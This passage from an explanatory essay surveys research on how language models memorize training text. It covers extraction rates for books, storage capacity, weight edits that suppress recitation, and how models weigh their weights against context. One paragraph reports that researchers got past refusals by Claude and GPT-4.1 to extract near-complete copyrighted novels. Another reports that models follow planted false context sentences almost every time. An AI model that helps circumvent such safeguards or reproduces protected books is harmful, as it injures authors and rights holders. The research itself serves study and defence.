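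The exact-match rule can understate memorization because the token probabilities are multiplied, so a single unlikely token makes an exact match unlikely. Suppose the model gives 49 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one, such as an unusual adjective, a probability of 0.01. The probability of an exact match drops to 0.6%, although the model may still reproduce everything except the adjective in about 60% of attempts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a few edits of the original. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Meta's Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text, and including two close variants raised the total to 35.8%.

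Adding up the probabilities of every variant is impossible, since replacing up to two of the 50 tokens already gives more than a trillion candidates. The researchers searched only among the most probable continuations, so their totals are minimums. Even so, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the probability of extraction rose from zero to more than 85%.

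A contract that banned memorization would have to state the lengths of the prompt and the continuation, the permitted edits and the minimum probability. Changing only the permitted edits nearly doubled how much of Wikipedia this model was found to have memorized.

### How unevenly models memorize books

A low average rate of memorization across a collection can hide a book that the model has memorized in full. Developers often describe memorization as rare, and average rates support them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization of 200 individual books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers picked half of them at random and chose the rest to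 include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

They calculated p_z for 100-token passages starting every ten characters throughout each book. They then reported coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one continuation whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. Its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96% at a threshold of 0.1% and 43% at a threshold of 50%. It had also memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, was below 0.4% at thresholds of 1% and above.

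Results for most books in most models were similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. Models also differed widely, and size did not fully explain the differences. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of similar size, although Meta trained all of them on Books3. Training choices evidently affect memorization, and a book's presence in the training set is a poor guide to how much of it the model can reproduce.

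High coverage means that someone can recover the book in short pieces, each prompted with some of its text. But given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

To check for false alarms, the researchers repeated the measurement on novels published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. The most probable passage in one of these novels had odds of about one in ten quadrillion.

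Their figures can still be too low. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% when the prompt contained 50 tokens and nearly 80% when it contained 800. A publisher testing with short prompts would have missed most of what the model had memorized. The method also requires token probabilities and a model that simply continues a text, so it cannot be applied directly to commercial chatbots.

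In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a book they could get four commercial models to write out. They tested eleven copyrighted books and two in the public domain in August and September 2025, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. In their best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially refused, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards, while Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request.

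Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts on copyrighted books yielded 10% or less, and a novel published after the models' training data ended yielded nothing. The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and reported single runs. GPT-4.1's low score mostly reflects its refusal to continue beyond the first chapter. A safeguard worked on that occasion, but the later chapters may still be in the weights.

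The systems also wrote much text that resembled the books without copying them. GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the characters and events of the opening of *A Game of Thrones* in largely different words, and it scored zero for that book. As with Darth Vader in Telford, the definition of memorization does not cover this kind of resemblance, although a novelist might object to it as strongly as to copying.

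### How much a model can store

A model can store some whole books but not everything its developer trained it on. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this limit by training small GPT-type models on random strings. They drew each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits of information and a string of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. Random strings have no grammar or facts that could help a model predict them, so any improvement in prediction must come from storing the strings themselves.

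The researchers counted the stored bits by measuring how much the model helps compress a text. If the model gives a text probability p, the text can be compressed to about −log₂ p bits, so the stored amount is the original size minus the compressed size. As the training set grew, the stored amount rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million weights, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings.

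Across model sizes, the storage limit was about 3.6 bits per weight, or parameter. Individual models ranged from about 2.9 to 3.9 bits at 16-bit precision. Using 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not increase how much data the models could store.

The estimate depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar test in which transformers learned random labels. Both figures measure how much the trained models memorized, and a better training method might fit more into the same number of parameters. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models of no more than about 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to commercial models is an extrapolation.

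Under either figure, the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights could memorize only a small fraction of its training corpus. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can hold 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary text takes up 2 bits per token in the weights and that the model stores nothing else, not even grammar. It could then hold 14.4 billion tokens, about 0.1% of its training text. At 0.78 bits per weight, the share would be about 0.02%.

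A model too small to memorize all its training data can still memorize individual texts. On the same assumption, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs 200,000 bits, the capacity of about 56,000 weights, or less than a millionth of a 70-billion-weight model. So a developer's claim that its model is far too small to contain its training data can be true even if the model contains *1984*.

### Text that the model could have guessed

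A model can also reproduce training text that it never needed to store. If a training file contains the numbers from 1 to 200, a model prompted with the first hundred will probably write the rest, as it would have without seeing that file. A literal reading of the definition might count this as memorization, since the output exactly copies a substantial part of a training document.

Morris and colleagues deal with this by subtracting what a reference model could predict. Their estimate of "unintended memorization" comes to

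max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ p_ref(x))

where p(x) is the probability that the tested model gives to the text x, and p_ref(x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. Suppose the tested model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99. If the reference model gives each token 0.5, the tested model holds about 49 bits about that passage in particular. If the reference model also gives each token 0.99, the result is zero. The tested model would produce the passage 60.5% of the time in both cases, so probabilistic extraction alone cannot tell them apart.

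The answer depends on the reference model. For their experiments on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a larger collection that included the tested model's data. Such a reference may have memorized a famous passage too, in which case the subtraction removes real memorization along with lucky guessing. Another measure, called counterfactual memorization, uses a reference model trained without the document in question. Like leave-one-out influence, it would make the story from the ten newspapers look unmemorized.

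Morris and colleagues trained models on web text from which they had removed all duplicates. With the largest training sets, the models completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so guessing explained all the extraction that remained. This does not contradict the findings on books, because popular novels and their best-known passages appear in many places online, whereas each passage in this experiment appeared only once.

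In the 2026 conference paper *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier looked for the distinction inside the network. They took passages that three Pythia models continue exactly for 32 tokens when prompted with the preceding 32. An earlier classification sorted such passages by whether they had more than five duplicates in the training data, followed a predictable template, or did neither. Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks to identify these categories from the models' attention patterns. These classifiers often failed, and on the hardest category they scored only 64.7% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

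A simpler division worked much better, scoring at least 89.0% on every category. It sorts passages into unmemorized ones, "guessed" ones, whose opening largely determines the rest, and "recalled" ones, which are all the others that the model completes exactly. One guessed passage was a list of drawing commands whose labels ran R23, R24, R25. One recalled passage came from a news commentary on the Germanwings air disaster that appeared 783 times in the training data. Three categories are easier to sort than four, but the new division still did better after the researchers adjusted for this.

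The classifiers performed worst on passages that were neither templates nor heavily duplicated. Dentan and colleagues concluded that models may not memorize text they have seen only a few times, and that many apparent examples are guesses or have near-duplicates that earlier researchers missed. If so, a model is unlikely to memorize a local newspaper's one-off report. The evidence comes only from attention patterns in Pythia models, and these patterns are an indirect guide to where a network stores memorized text.

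A model can most easily complete a passage without having memorized it when the passage is short or formulaic. If a model is given "The harbour bridge will close on Monday for eleven months, the city" and supplies "engineer said", that isn't evidence that it memorized the article. A test should therefore use long, distinctive passages from the newspaper and compare the results with those for articles published after the model's training ended.

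### Passages that everyone quotes

Even when a model reproduces a long passage it could not have guessed, the passage does not always reveal which document the model learned it from. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues found that it could complete four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which Phi 4 had very likely learned from websites. Similarly, the seven largest models in the study had memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, which both contain lines that many websites quote.

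The phrase "that specific piece of training data" is hard to apply here. Phi 4 memorized the Obama passage from a source other than Coates's book, which was not in its training data. A publisher who found only such passages would have no proof that the developer had used the book. To support that claim, the publisher would need memorized text that appears in the book and almost nowhere else.

If a developer excludes a novel because its publisher refused permission, but trains on thousands of reviews and fan pages that quote it, the model may still memorize the novel's best-known paragraphs almost word for word. Excluding the novel's file therefore cannot guarantee that the model will not memorize parts of the work.

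### Facts without a fixed wording

The definition excludes information that a model has learned without also learning its wording. If a chatbot answers from its weights that the harbour bridge will be shut for almost a year, it has not reproduced a substantial part of the article, however many copies the developer used. The answer still clearly depends on what was in the training data.

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades et al., 2024) proposes a broader measure, distributional memorization, which is how closely a model's probabilities follow the frequencies in its training data. The researchers pair phrases from questions with related phrases from the answers and count how often each pair appears in the same document. With invented numbers, if 200 training documents mention "harbour bridge" and 150 of those also contain "eleven months", the estimate for that answer is 150/200,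 or 75%. They calculate the rank correlation between these estimates and the model's own probabilities over all the pairs in a test. A high correlation means that the model tends to give higher probabilities to answers that appeared more often alongside the question phrases in its training documents.

They applied the measure to Pythia models with between 13 million and 12 billion weights. The effect was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad exam of world knowledge, and statistically insignificant for translation. Larger models did better on all of these tasks, but their probabilities followed the training data more closely only on trivia. On translation and reasoning, larger models improved while producing more novel output.

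The result depends on how researchers describe the training data. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a method that predicts each token from the longest preceding string that occurs in the corpus. Wang and colleagues had earlier compared this approach with their phrase pairs and found that the pairs explained the models' behaviour better, because related words are often far apart in a document.

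Distributional memorization cannot show that a model holds a copy of any text or identify the document behind an answer. The bridge story would add to the count whether it came from the newspaper, the council or a bus company. The measure also treats generalization as the opposite of memorization, so it cannot detect a model doing both at once. It is useful for studying which abilities depend on how often facts appear in the training data, but a newspaper could not base a contract on it. A clause banning memorization in Cooper and Grimmelmann's sense would be easier to test, and it would still allow the model to tell users how long the bridge will be closed.

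## Do memorization and general ability use different parts of the network?

A newspaper that allows training but bans memorization wants the developer to discard the wording of the bridge article and keep everything else the model learned. If the model has already memorized the article, the developer can filter the model's answers. It could also edit the model's weights, if the parts of the network that recite text differ from the parts that do everything else. One research team suppressed most recitation in a language model by editing its weights, which slightly weakened many of its other abilities. Another has found that networks memorize by making small changes to the mechanisms they already use to generalize. Both findings can be right, because it may be possible to undo those changes without removing the shared mechanisms.

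### Sharp for one text, flat for many

The main evidence for separate mechanisms comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues searched for memorized text using the curvature of the loss, which influence functions also rely on (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). A direction in weight space is a set of small changes to many weights. It is sharp if a small step along it makes the loss rise steeply, and flat if the loss hardly changes.

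Earlier studies measured curvature for one training example at a time and found that memorized examples are sharp. The model needs precise values of certain weights to recite a passage exactly, so a small change to them breaks the recitation. Averaging over many examples reverses the pattern, because each memorized passage is sharp in its own direction, which the other passages do not depend on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction stores only the bridge article. Its curvature is 100 on the article and zero on 999 other texts, so the average is 0.1. Another direction helps verbs agree with their subjects and has a curvature of 2 on every text. The memorizing direction is then 50 times sharper than the grammar direction on the article alone, but 20 times flatter when averaged over all the texts.

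Loss curvature is also related to memorization in diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that average curvature, in this case measured with respect to the input, is a good indicator of how much a model has memorized. But the curvature of a single image does not predict whether the model will copy that image.

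To estimate the average curvature, Merullo and colleagues applied K-FAC to one weight matrix at a time. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the activations a that entered it and the gradients g of the loss at its output, then averaged these into two covariance matrices:

A = average of a aᵀ, G = average of g gᵀ, curvature of W ≈ G ⊗ A

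A describes the input patterns that W commonly receives, and G describes the output patterns that strongly affect the loss. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies the whole of A. The eigenvectors of A, written v₁, v₂ and so on, are its independent patterns, and each has an eigenvalue μ that measures its strength. G likewise has eigenvectors u and eigenvalues λ. The team rewrote the weight matrix in terms of these patterns:

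W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ

Each term is a component that responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern, and its curvature is roughly λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total. It sets Cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest and adds the kept components into an ordinary weight matrix. If the λ values are 3 and 1 and the μ values are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first accounts for 60% of the total, so a 60% threshold keeps only that component, even if a discarded one has a larger coefficient C.

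### What the edit removed

The team applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, which has seven billion weights. They edited two weight matrices in the feed-forward part of each of layers 23, 24 and 25 (out of 32), keeping 60% of the curvature. The method doesn't need a list of texts to remove, although the team used known memorized passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

Given 64 tokens from a memorized training passage, the model reproduced the next 48 exactly for 99.9% of the passages tested before the edit and 3.4% after it. On famous historical quotations not used to tune the edit, exact completion of the last eight tokens fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text, which is the exponential of the average next-token loss, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens.

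The benchmark results varied by type of task. The ranges below cover the benchmarks that Merullo and colleagues plotted, and the last column gives one benchmark from each group.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0% to 72.0% |
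| Questions answered from the weights | 74–86% | TriviaQA alone: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% | Memorized training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

TriviaQA gives the most useful comparison because both rows use the same kind of trivia test. The edited model lost about 13 points when it answered without a source text and 4 points when it had one, so the edit harmed recall more than reading. It harmed recall of common facts least. The model's accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value.

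In arithmetic, the edited model often reasoned correctly and then miscalculated. In a word problem about sheep, it wrote out the same steps as the original model and arrived at 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The plotted range leaves out the worst cases. On a test of multi-step arithmetic, the score fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, so the model kept only about 40% of its original performance.

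The evidence that logic improved is weaker. The gain was on Boolean expressions, one of 27 tasks in a suite whose average score fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. In the team's example of an improvement, the edited model reached the right answer despite grouping the expression in the wrong order and evaluating "False or not True" as true.

### Could general damage explain it?

An edit that made the model slightly worse at everything could also have produced the main result. A model that got each token right 93% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 48-token passage only about 3% of the time, and the edit did raise perplexity by a fifth. But general damage does not easily explain the TriviaQA results, or why accuracy on computer-science questions barely changed (26.1% before the edit, 26.3% after) while accuracy on mathematics questions from the same benchmark fell by a third.

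It is also unclear how much the effect depends on curvature. The team tried a simpler edit based on singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into components and ranks them by size, without using any text. After this edit, the 7B model still completed 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, and its perplexity was slightly lower than after the curvature edit. Curvature helped more in a one-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, which still completed 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the simpler one. The 7B model still completed 60.0% of the quotations after BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that needs a list of texts to forget.

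The components responded to both memorized text and other text. At one layer, the flattest half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorized text, and the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Merullo and colleagues did not remove the high-curvature components to check whether recitation survived, so their result is a single dissociation.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using networks small enough to calculate the curvature of each layer exactly. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 small photographs and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs stayed close to its maximum, while accuracy on the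 noise images fell from 100% to under 30%. They could not separate memorization from general ability at all in the last layer.

The result also depended on the data they used to measure curvature. In a second experiment they gave wrong labels to 10% of the photographs. In one of the later layers, the edit worked well when they calculated curvature from correctly labelled photographs alone and less well when they included the mislabelled ones. Someone editing a model this way would need to know beforehand which examples the network had to memorize to get the cleanest separation.

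### Wrong answers built on right ones

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied memorization of wrong labels step by step. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of them with wrong answers, such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct sum is 7564). Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the correct one, so the model could match it only by memorizing.

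By step 4,000 of training, the model gave the correct sum for nearly all of the mislabelled problems, although it had never seen those correct answers. From about step 5,000, it began to give the memorized wrong answers instead, but it still computed the correct ones. The researchers used the logit lens, a technique that decodes a layer's activity as if it were the final output. In the next-to-last layer, this gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled problems and the memorized digit for about a tenth. In the last layer, the memorized digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

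A second model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The rule is to find Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. If the model has memorized a wrong answer to this question, it can give that answer without identifying Drew. Yet when the researchers deleted the signal for Drew from the network's activity, the model also got worse at giving memorized answers, though the effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions.

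They also compared circuits, the smallest sets of components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour on their own. The circuit for the correct answers appeared to be contained within the circuit for the memorized ones. In the addition model, memorization mostly added small exceptions to neurons that already took part in adding. For example, the activation of the most important neuron for 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 to 0.18 on that problem after the model memorized the wrong answer, while its response to most other sums kept roughly the same pattern.

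Because the exceptions were built on top of the rule, the researchers could remove them. When they replaced the activity of a higher feed-forward layer with its activity from before the memorization stage, most of the memorized answers disappeared and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%. Disabling the attention heads that read the leading digits sharply reduced the model's ability to add but did less harm to the memorized answers, which drew on more of the digits. Together, the two interventions meet the formal test for a double dissociation, even though the circuits for the two abilities overlap almost entirely. This illustrates a warning from neuropsychology that a double dissociation does not prove that a system has separate modules.

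Goodfire's experiments with image models fit this account. The team trained image classifiers on data with 10% random labels, then applied the curvature edit. The share of images given the memorized label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share given the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, so the models could often still give the true answer after the edit removed the exception.

### Reciting with ordinary language skills

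Natural text seldom contradicts what a model has learned in general. The bridge article follows English grammar and newspaper style, so a model can predict much of it correctly without having stored it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that this makes verbatim memorization very hard to isolate.

One study continued training several Pythia models on data that included passages published after the original training data ended, and ran a matching control without those passages. Versions of a model from later in training predicted text better and memorized longer stretches. Models also generally memorized natural passages better than the same tokens in shuffled order. If memorized passages were kept in a separate store that looked them up by their unusual strings, shuffled text should have been at least as easy to memorize.

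The researchers then replaced the network's internal state at the start of a memorized passage with its state from an unrelated text. Some of the later tokens changed, so the model had been relying on that opening to recall them. Others stayed the same, and ordinary language ability accounts for those. Goodfire's edited 7B model produced a similar mixture. Given "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four," it continued "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they". It had lost the exact wording of *Harry Potter* but kept the address and the sentence structure.

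Huang, Yang and Potts expected it to be very difficult to remove memorized text without making the model worse. Goodfire's edit fits that expectation. It removed most exact recitation and preserved logic, but made the model worse at arithmetic, facts and predicting ordinary text. The removal was also incomplete. When the team shifted where the prompts began, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

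Label noise and natural text also differ in when memorization happens. The addition model learned the rule first and the exceptions later. *Don't Forget!* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tracked passages that Pythia models had memorized by the end of training and found that memorization overlapped with general learning. By step 10,000, early in training, a Pythia model with one billion weights ranked the correct next token first more than 80% of the time in those passages. Its score on a grammar test levelled off at around the same step. A newspaper paragraph also gives the model practice in English, whereas a wrong sum conflicts with the rule for adding.

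When a memorized passage appeared more than five times in the training data, updates from other texts tended to undo what the model had learned, and the repeated copies had to keep restoring it. Memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer met little of this interference. A model's memory of a widely copied story therefore depends partly on how often the story recurs, so reprints of the bridge article would help the model retain it.

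### Neurons, heads and layers

Several teams have looked for a smaller part of the network responsible for recitation, and they have found it in different places. According to Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Stoehr and colleagues identified a single important attention head in an early layer of GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model, that attends mainly to rare tokens. Dentan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Menta and colleagues switched off attention in the highest layers, which reduced recitation and preserved performance. Goodfire edited feed-forward layers about three-quarters of the way up.

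These results conflict only if each team found where the model stores the text. To recite a passage, the network must recognize the opening, find the continuation and produce dozens of tokens without a mistake, so damage at many points can stop the recitation. Showing that recitation needs a particular head therefore doesn't show that the head stores the text.

Lasy and colleagues separated two of these steps in GPT-Neo 125M by looking for one circuit that starts a memorized continuation and another that keeps it going. The circuit for starting could also keep the recitation going, but the circuit for continuing could not start it. Interventions that stopped recitation of Wikipedia passages also worked on code, emails and web pages, while interventions that triggered it transferred less well. Blocking recitation may therefore involve parts of the network that many texts share, while triggering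 it may involve parts specific to the kind of text.

Eichin and colleagues found the smallest sets of weights whose removal stops recitation. They estimated how much each weight would help the model learn 64 memorized passages, then set the most helpful weights to zero. In the one-billion-weight Pythia model, zeroing fewer than one weight in ten thousand stopped the model from reciting any of the passages exactly and raised the loss on 64 comparison passages by less than 0.1. In models of up to one billion weights, disabling a single attention head was also enough to stop exact recitation. However, the comparison passages are a narrow check on general ability, and the researchers did not look for weights whose removal would harm general ability but spare recitation.

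In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained on-off switches to disable as many attention heads as possible without worsening prediction on Wikipedia text. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, the switches turned off 729 of 1,200 heads. The model could then recite 473 passages for 32 tokens, down from 5,540, and its perplexity on the Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. As a control, which the other studies lack, they switched off the same number of heads at random. This left only 330 recitable passages but raised perplexity to 146.82. Recitation stops when almost any large part of the network fails, so a fall in recitation is weak evidence that memorization is separate unless other abilities survive.

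Their results for Pythia-6.9B are more telling. Of 20,000 memorized passages, the model could still recite 3,500 after the researchers removed 374 chosen heads, and 4,751 after they removed 374 random ones. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 6.73 after the chosen removals and 17.20 after the random ones. The randomly damaged model was worse at predicting text but better at reciting it, so a difference in overall damage cannot explain both results. This meets the formal test for a double dissociation, but it does not show that the network has a separate memory module. When the researchers chose heads to remove while preserving performance on another benchmark, they got a different set, and removing that set also reduced recitation. Removing each set preserved performance on the benchmark used to choose it, but the researchers did not report the effect on other abilities.

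Finding where a network stores a passage doesn't make it possible to remove that passage alone. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) cites benchmark tests by Chang and colleagues, in which removing the neurons for one memorized sequence often damaged the model's memory of others. Bernstein and colleagues saw a similar effect in their image classifier, where removing nine directions tied to a single noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%. Doing the same for a single photograph hardly affected the other photographs.

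### Recall against reasoning

Related studies test whether a model uses different parts to recall facts and to reason. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports such a separation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Disabling the components that were more active during recall lowered accuracy by 15% on factual questions and 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling the reasoning components lowered accuracy by 3% on factual questions and 14% on reasoning questions. Disabling an equally large random set of components lowered accuracy by 2% on both.

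The evidence behind this pattern is weak. The experiment used 30 questions of each kind, so each of the main effects amounts to four or five answers. According to the summary, early layers handle recall and deeper layers handle reasoning, but the researchers' table lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 as specialized for reasoning, and most of the recall layers lie between layers 2 and 18. Some of the reasoning questions also supplied the facts in the prompt. One prompt included the facts that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. The difference between the two sets could therefore partly reflect whether the model had to recall the facts or could read them.

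Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, identified neurons whose activity differed between memorized and reasoned answers, then shifted that activity while the model answered. In one task, a model had learned to associate a name with a colour, but the prompt implied a different colour. Shifting GPT-2 from the memorized answer to the reasoned one worked in 83.7% of cases, and the reverse worked in 35.8%. This shows that the network's activity carries information about which sort of answer is coming, but not that either ability would survive losing the neurons the other uses.

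Other researchers have looked for a single direction in a network's activity that separates the two kinds of task. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that such a direction can exist but points out that studying one version of a model cannot show whether the direction stays the same after further training. An operator who used the direction as a control would have to recheck it after every update.

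The clearest double dissociation in this literature is between copying words and copying tokens from the context, but it concerns reading rather than memorized text. For memorization, the addition model and the Pythia pruning test meet the formal requirement for a double dissociation, although the mechanisms overlap. Fartale and colleagues' result also meets it, but on too few questions to be strong evidence. The Goodfire edit and Eichin and colleagues' ablations are single dissociations. None of these studies shows a way to destroy a language model's general ability while leaving its recitation intact.

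### A gradient, with two reasons for the middle

The studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, partly because they examine different kinds of memorized data. Bernstein and colleagues saw this difference within a single kind of network when they measured how much each training example contributed to each direction in the first layer. Noise images contributed mainly to the flat directions. Mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion across all directions, presumably because a photograph of a dog labelled "truck" still uses what the network knows about dogs. Random noise therefore comes closest to having its own storage, while a wrong label is an exception attached to general knowledge. Natural text relies on shared skills, as a mislabelled photograph does, but like noise it also needs some details that no other text supplies.

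The evidence supports a gradient, with logic and reading the most robust, recall of verbatim text the most fragile, and facts and arithmetic in between. But this gradient reflects how much each task depends on weights that few texts use, which only roughly matches how much it depends on memory. Common facts, such as a country's largest city, behave almost like general knowledge, while rarer ones, such as a company's chief executive, behave more like memorized sentences. Arithmetic could be in the middle because the model has memorized many sums, or because exact calculation requires precise weights that ordinary prose rarely uses. Merullo and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their results. The ordering comes mainly from one method applied to one family of models.

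Removing everything at the fragile end might also be a mistake. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that many realistic tasks need both memorization and generalization at once. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of penguins, which differ from other birds in many ways. A model that memorizes penguins as an exception can keep its general rules about birds, whereas forcing penguins to fit those rules might distort the rules.

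An edit like Goodfire's acts on memorized text in general, so a developer could not use it to remove the newspaper's bridge article and leave the Constitution or the novels of a publisher that had granted permission. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* calls the method "heavy-handed". The edit would probably also remove some knowledge that the newspaper was happy to share, because the edited model lost rare facts most often, and the closing date of one local bridge is a rare fact. Developers could instead plan for separation during training, as in a design called Memorization Sinks that assigns each sequence its own neurons, though natural text proved harder to remove that way than random strings.

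## Recall from the weights versus reading from the context

A chatbot can answer a question about the harbour bridge by recalling facts from its weights or by reading a retrieved document in its context. An operator can delete the bridge article from a retrieval store with an ordinary database command, which is far easier than removing the information from the weights. But the deletion has little effect on the answer if the model was relying on its weights.

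### The false-capital experiment

When a model's weights and its context hold the same answer, the reply does not reveal which one it came from, so researchers make the two disagree. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model that replies "London" has used the context, and one that replies "Warsaw" has used its weights. Pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals gave nearly 63,000 prompts. Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion weights, gave the false capital 26% of the time and the true one 43% of the time. The more often a country's name appeared in the training text, the more often the model gave the capital it had learned.

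More recent commercial models almost always follow the context in this test. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models followed it less often when they had already answered from their weights and were then given the false sentence as a "new source". In that setting, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, and all five models in the study followed it less often on popular subjects. An instruction to use their own knowledge reduced the rate further, to between 6% and 71% depending on the model.

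### How copying and recall work

Copying depends largely on induction heads, which are attention heads that find and copy relevant tokens (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*). In the prompt "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a previous-token head in an early layer looks back one position from "Google" and records there that "by" came before it. At the second "by", an induction head in a later layer finds the position with the matching record and copies "Google".

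*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) supports this two-step account by measuring how far each head's output departs from what average word statistics predict. Previous-token heads departed very little because they always look one place back. Three induction heads were among the twenty that departed most, because training-text statistics cannot predict a pairing that first appears in the prompt.

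According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), a network recalls a fact by first adding many related terms to its representation of the question's subject, here "iPhone". It then moves the attribute that the question asks for to the last position, where it predicts the next token. In GPT-2, feed-forward layers did this last step for 31.3% of queries, and attention layers did it for substantially more. Attention is therefore often the last step in recall as well as in reading from the context. This is one reason the hypothesis that attention layers read from the context and feed-forward layers store facts is too simple.

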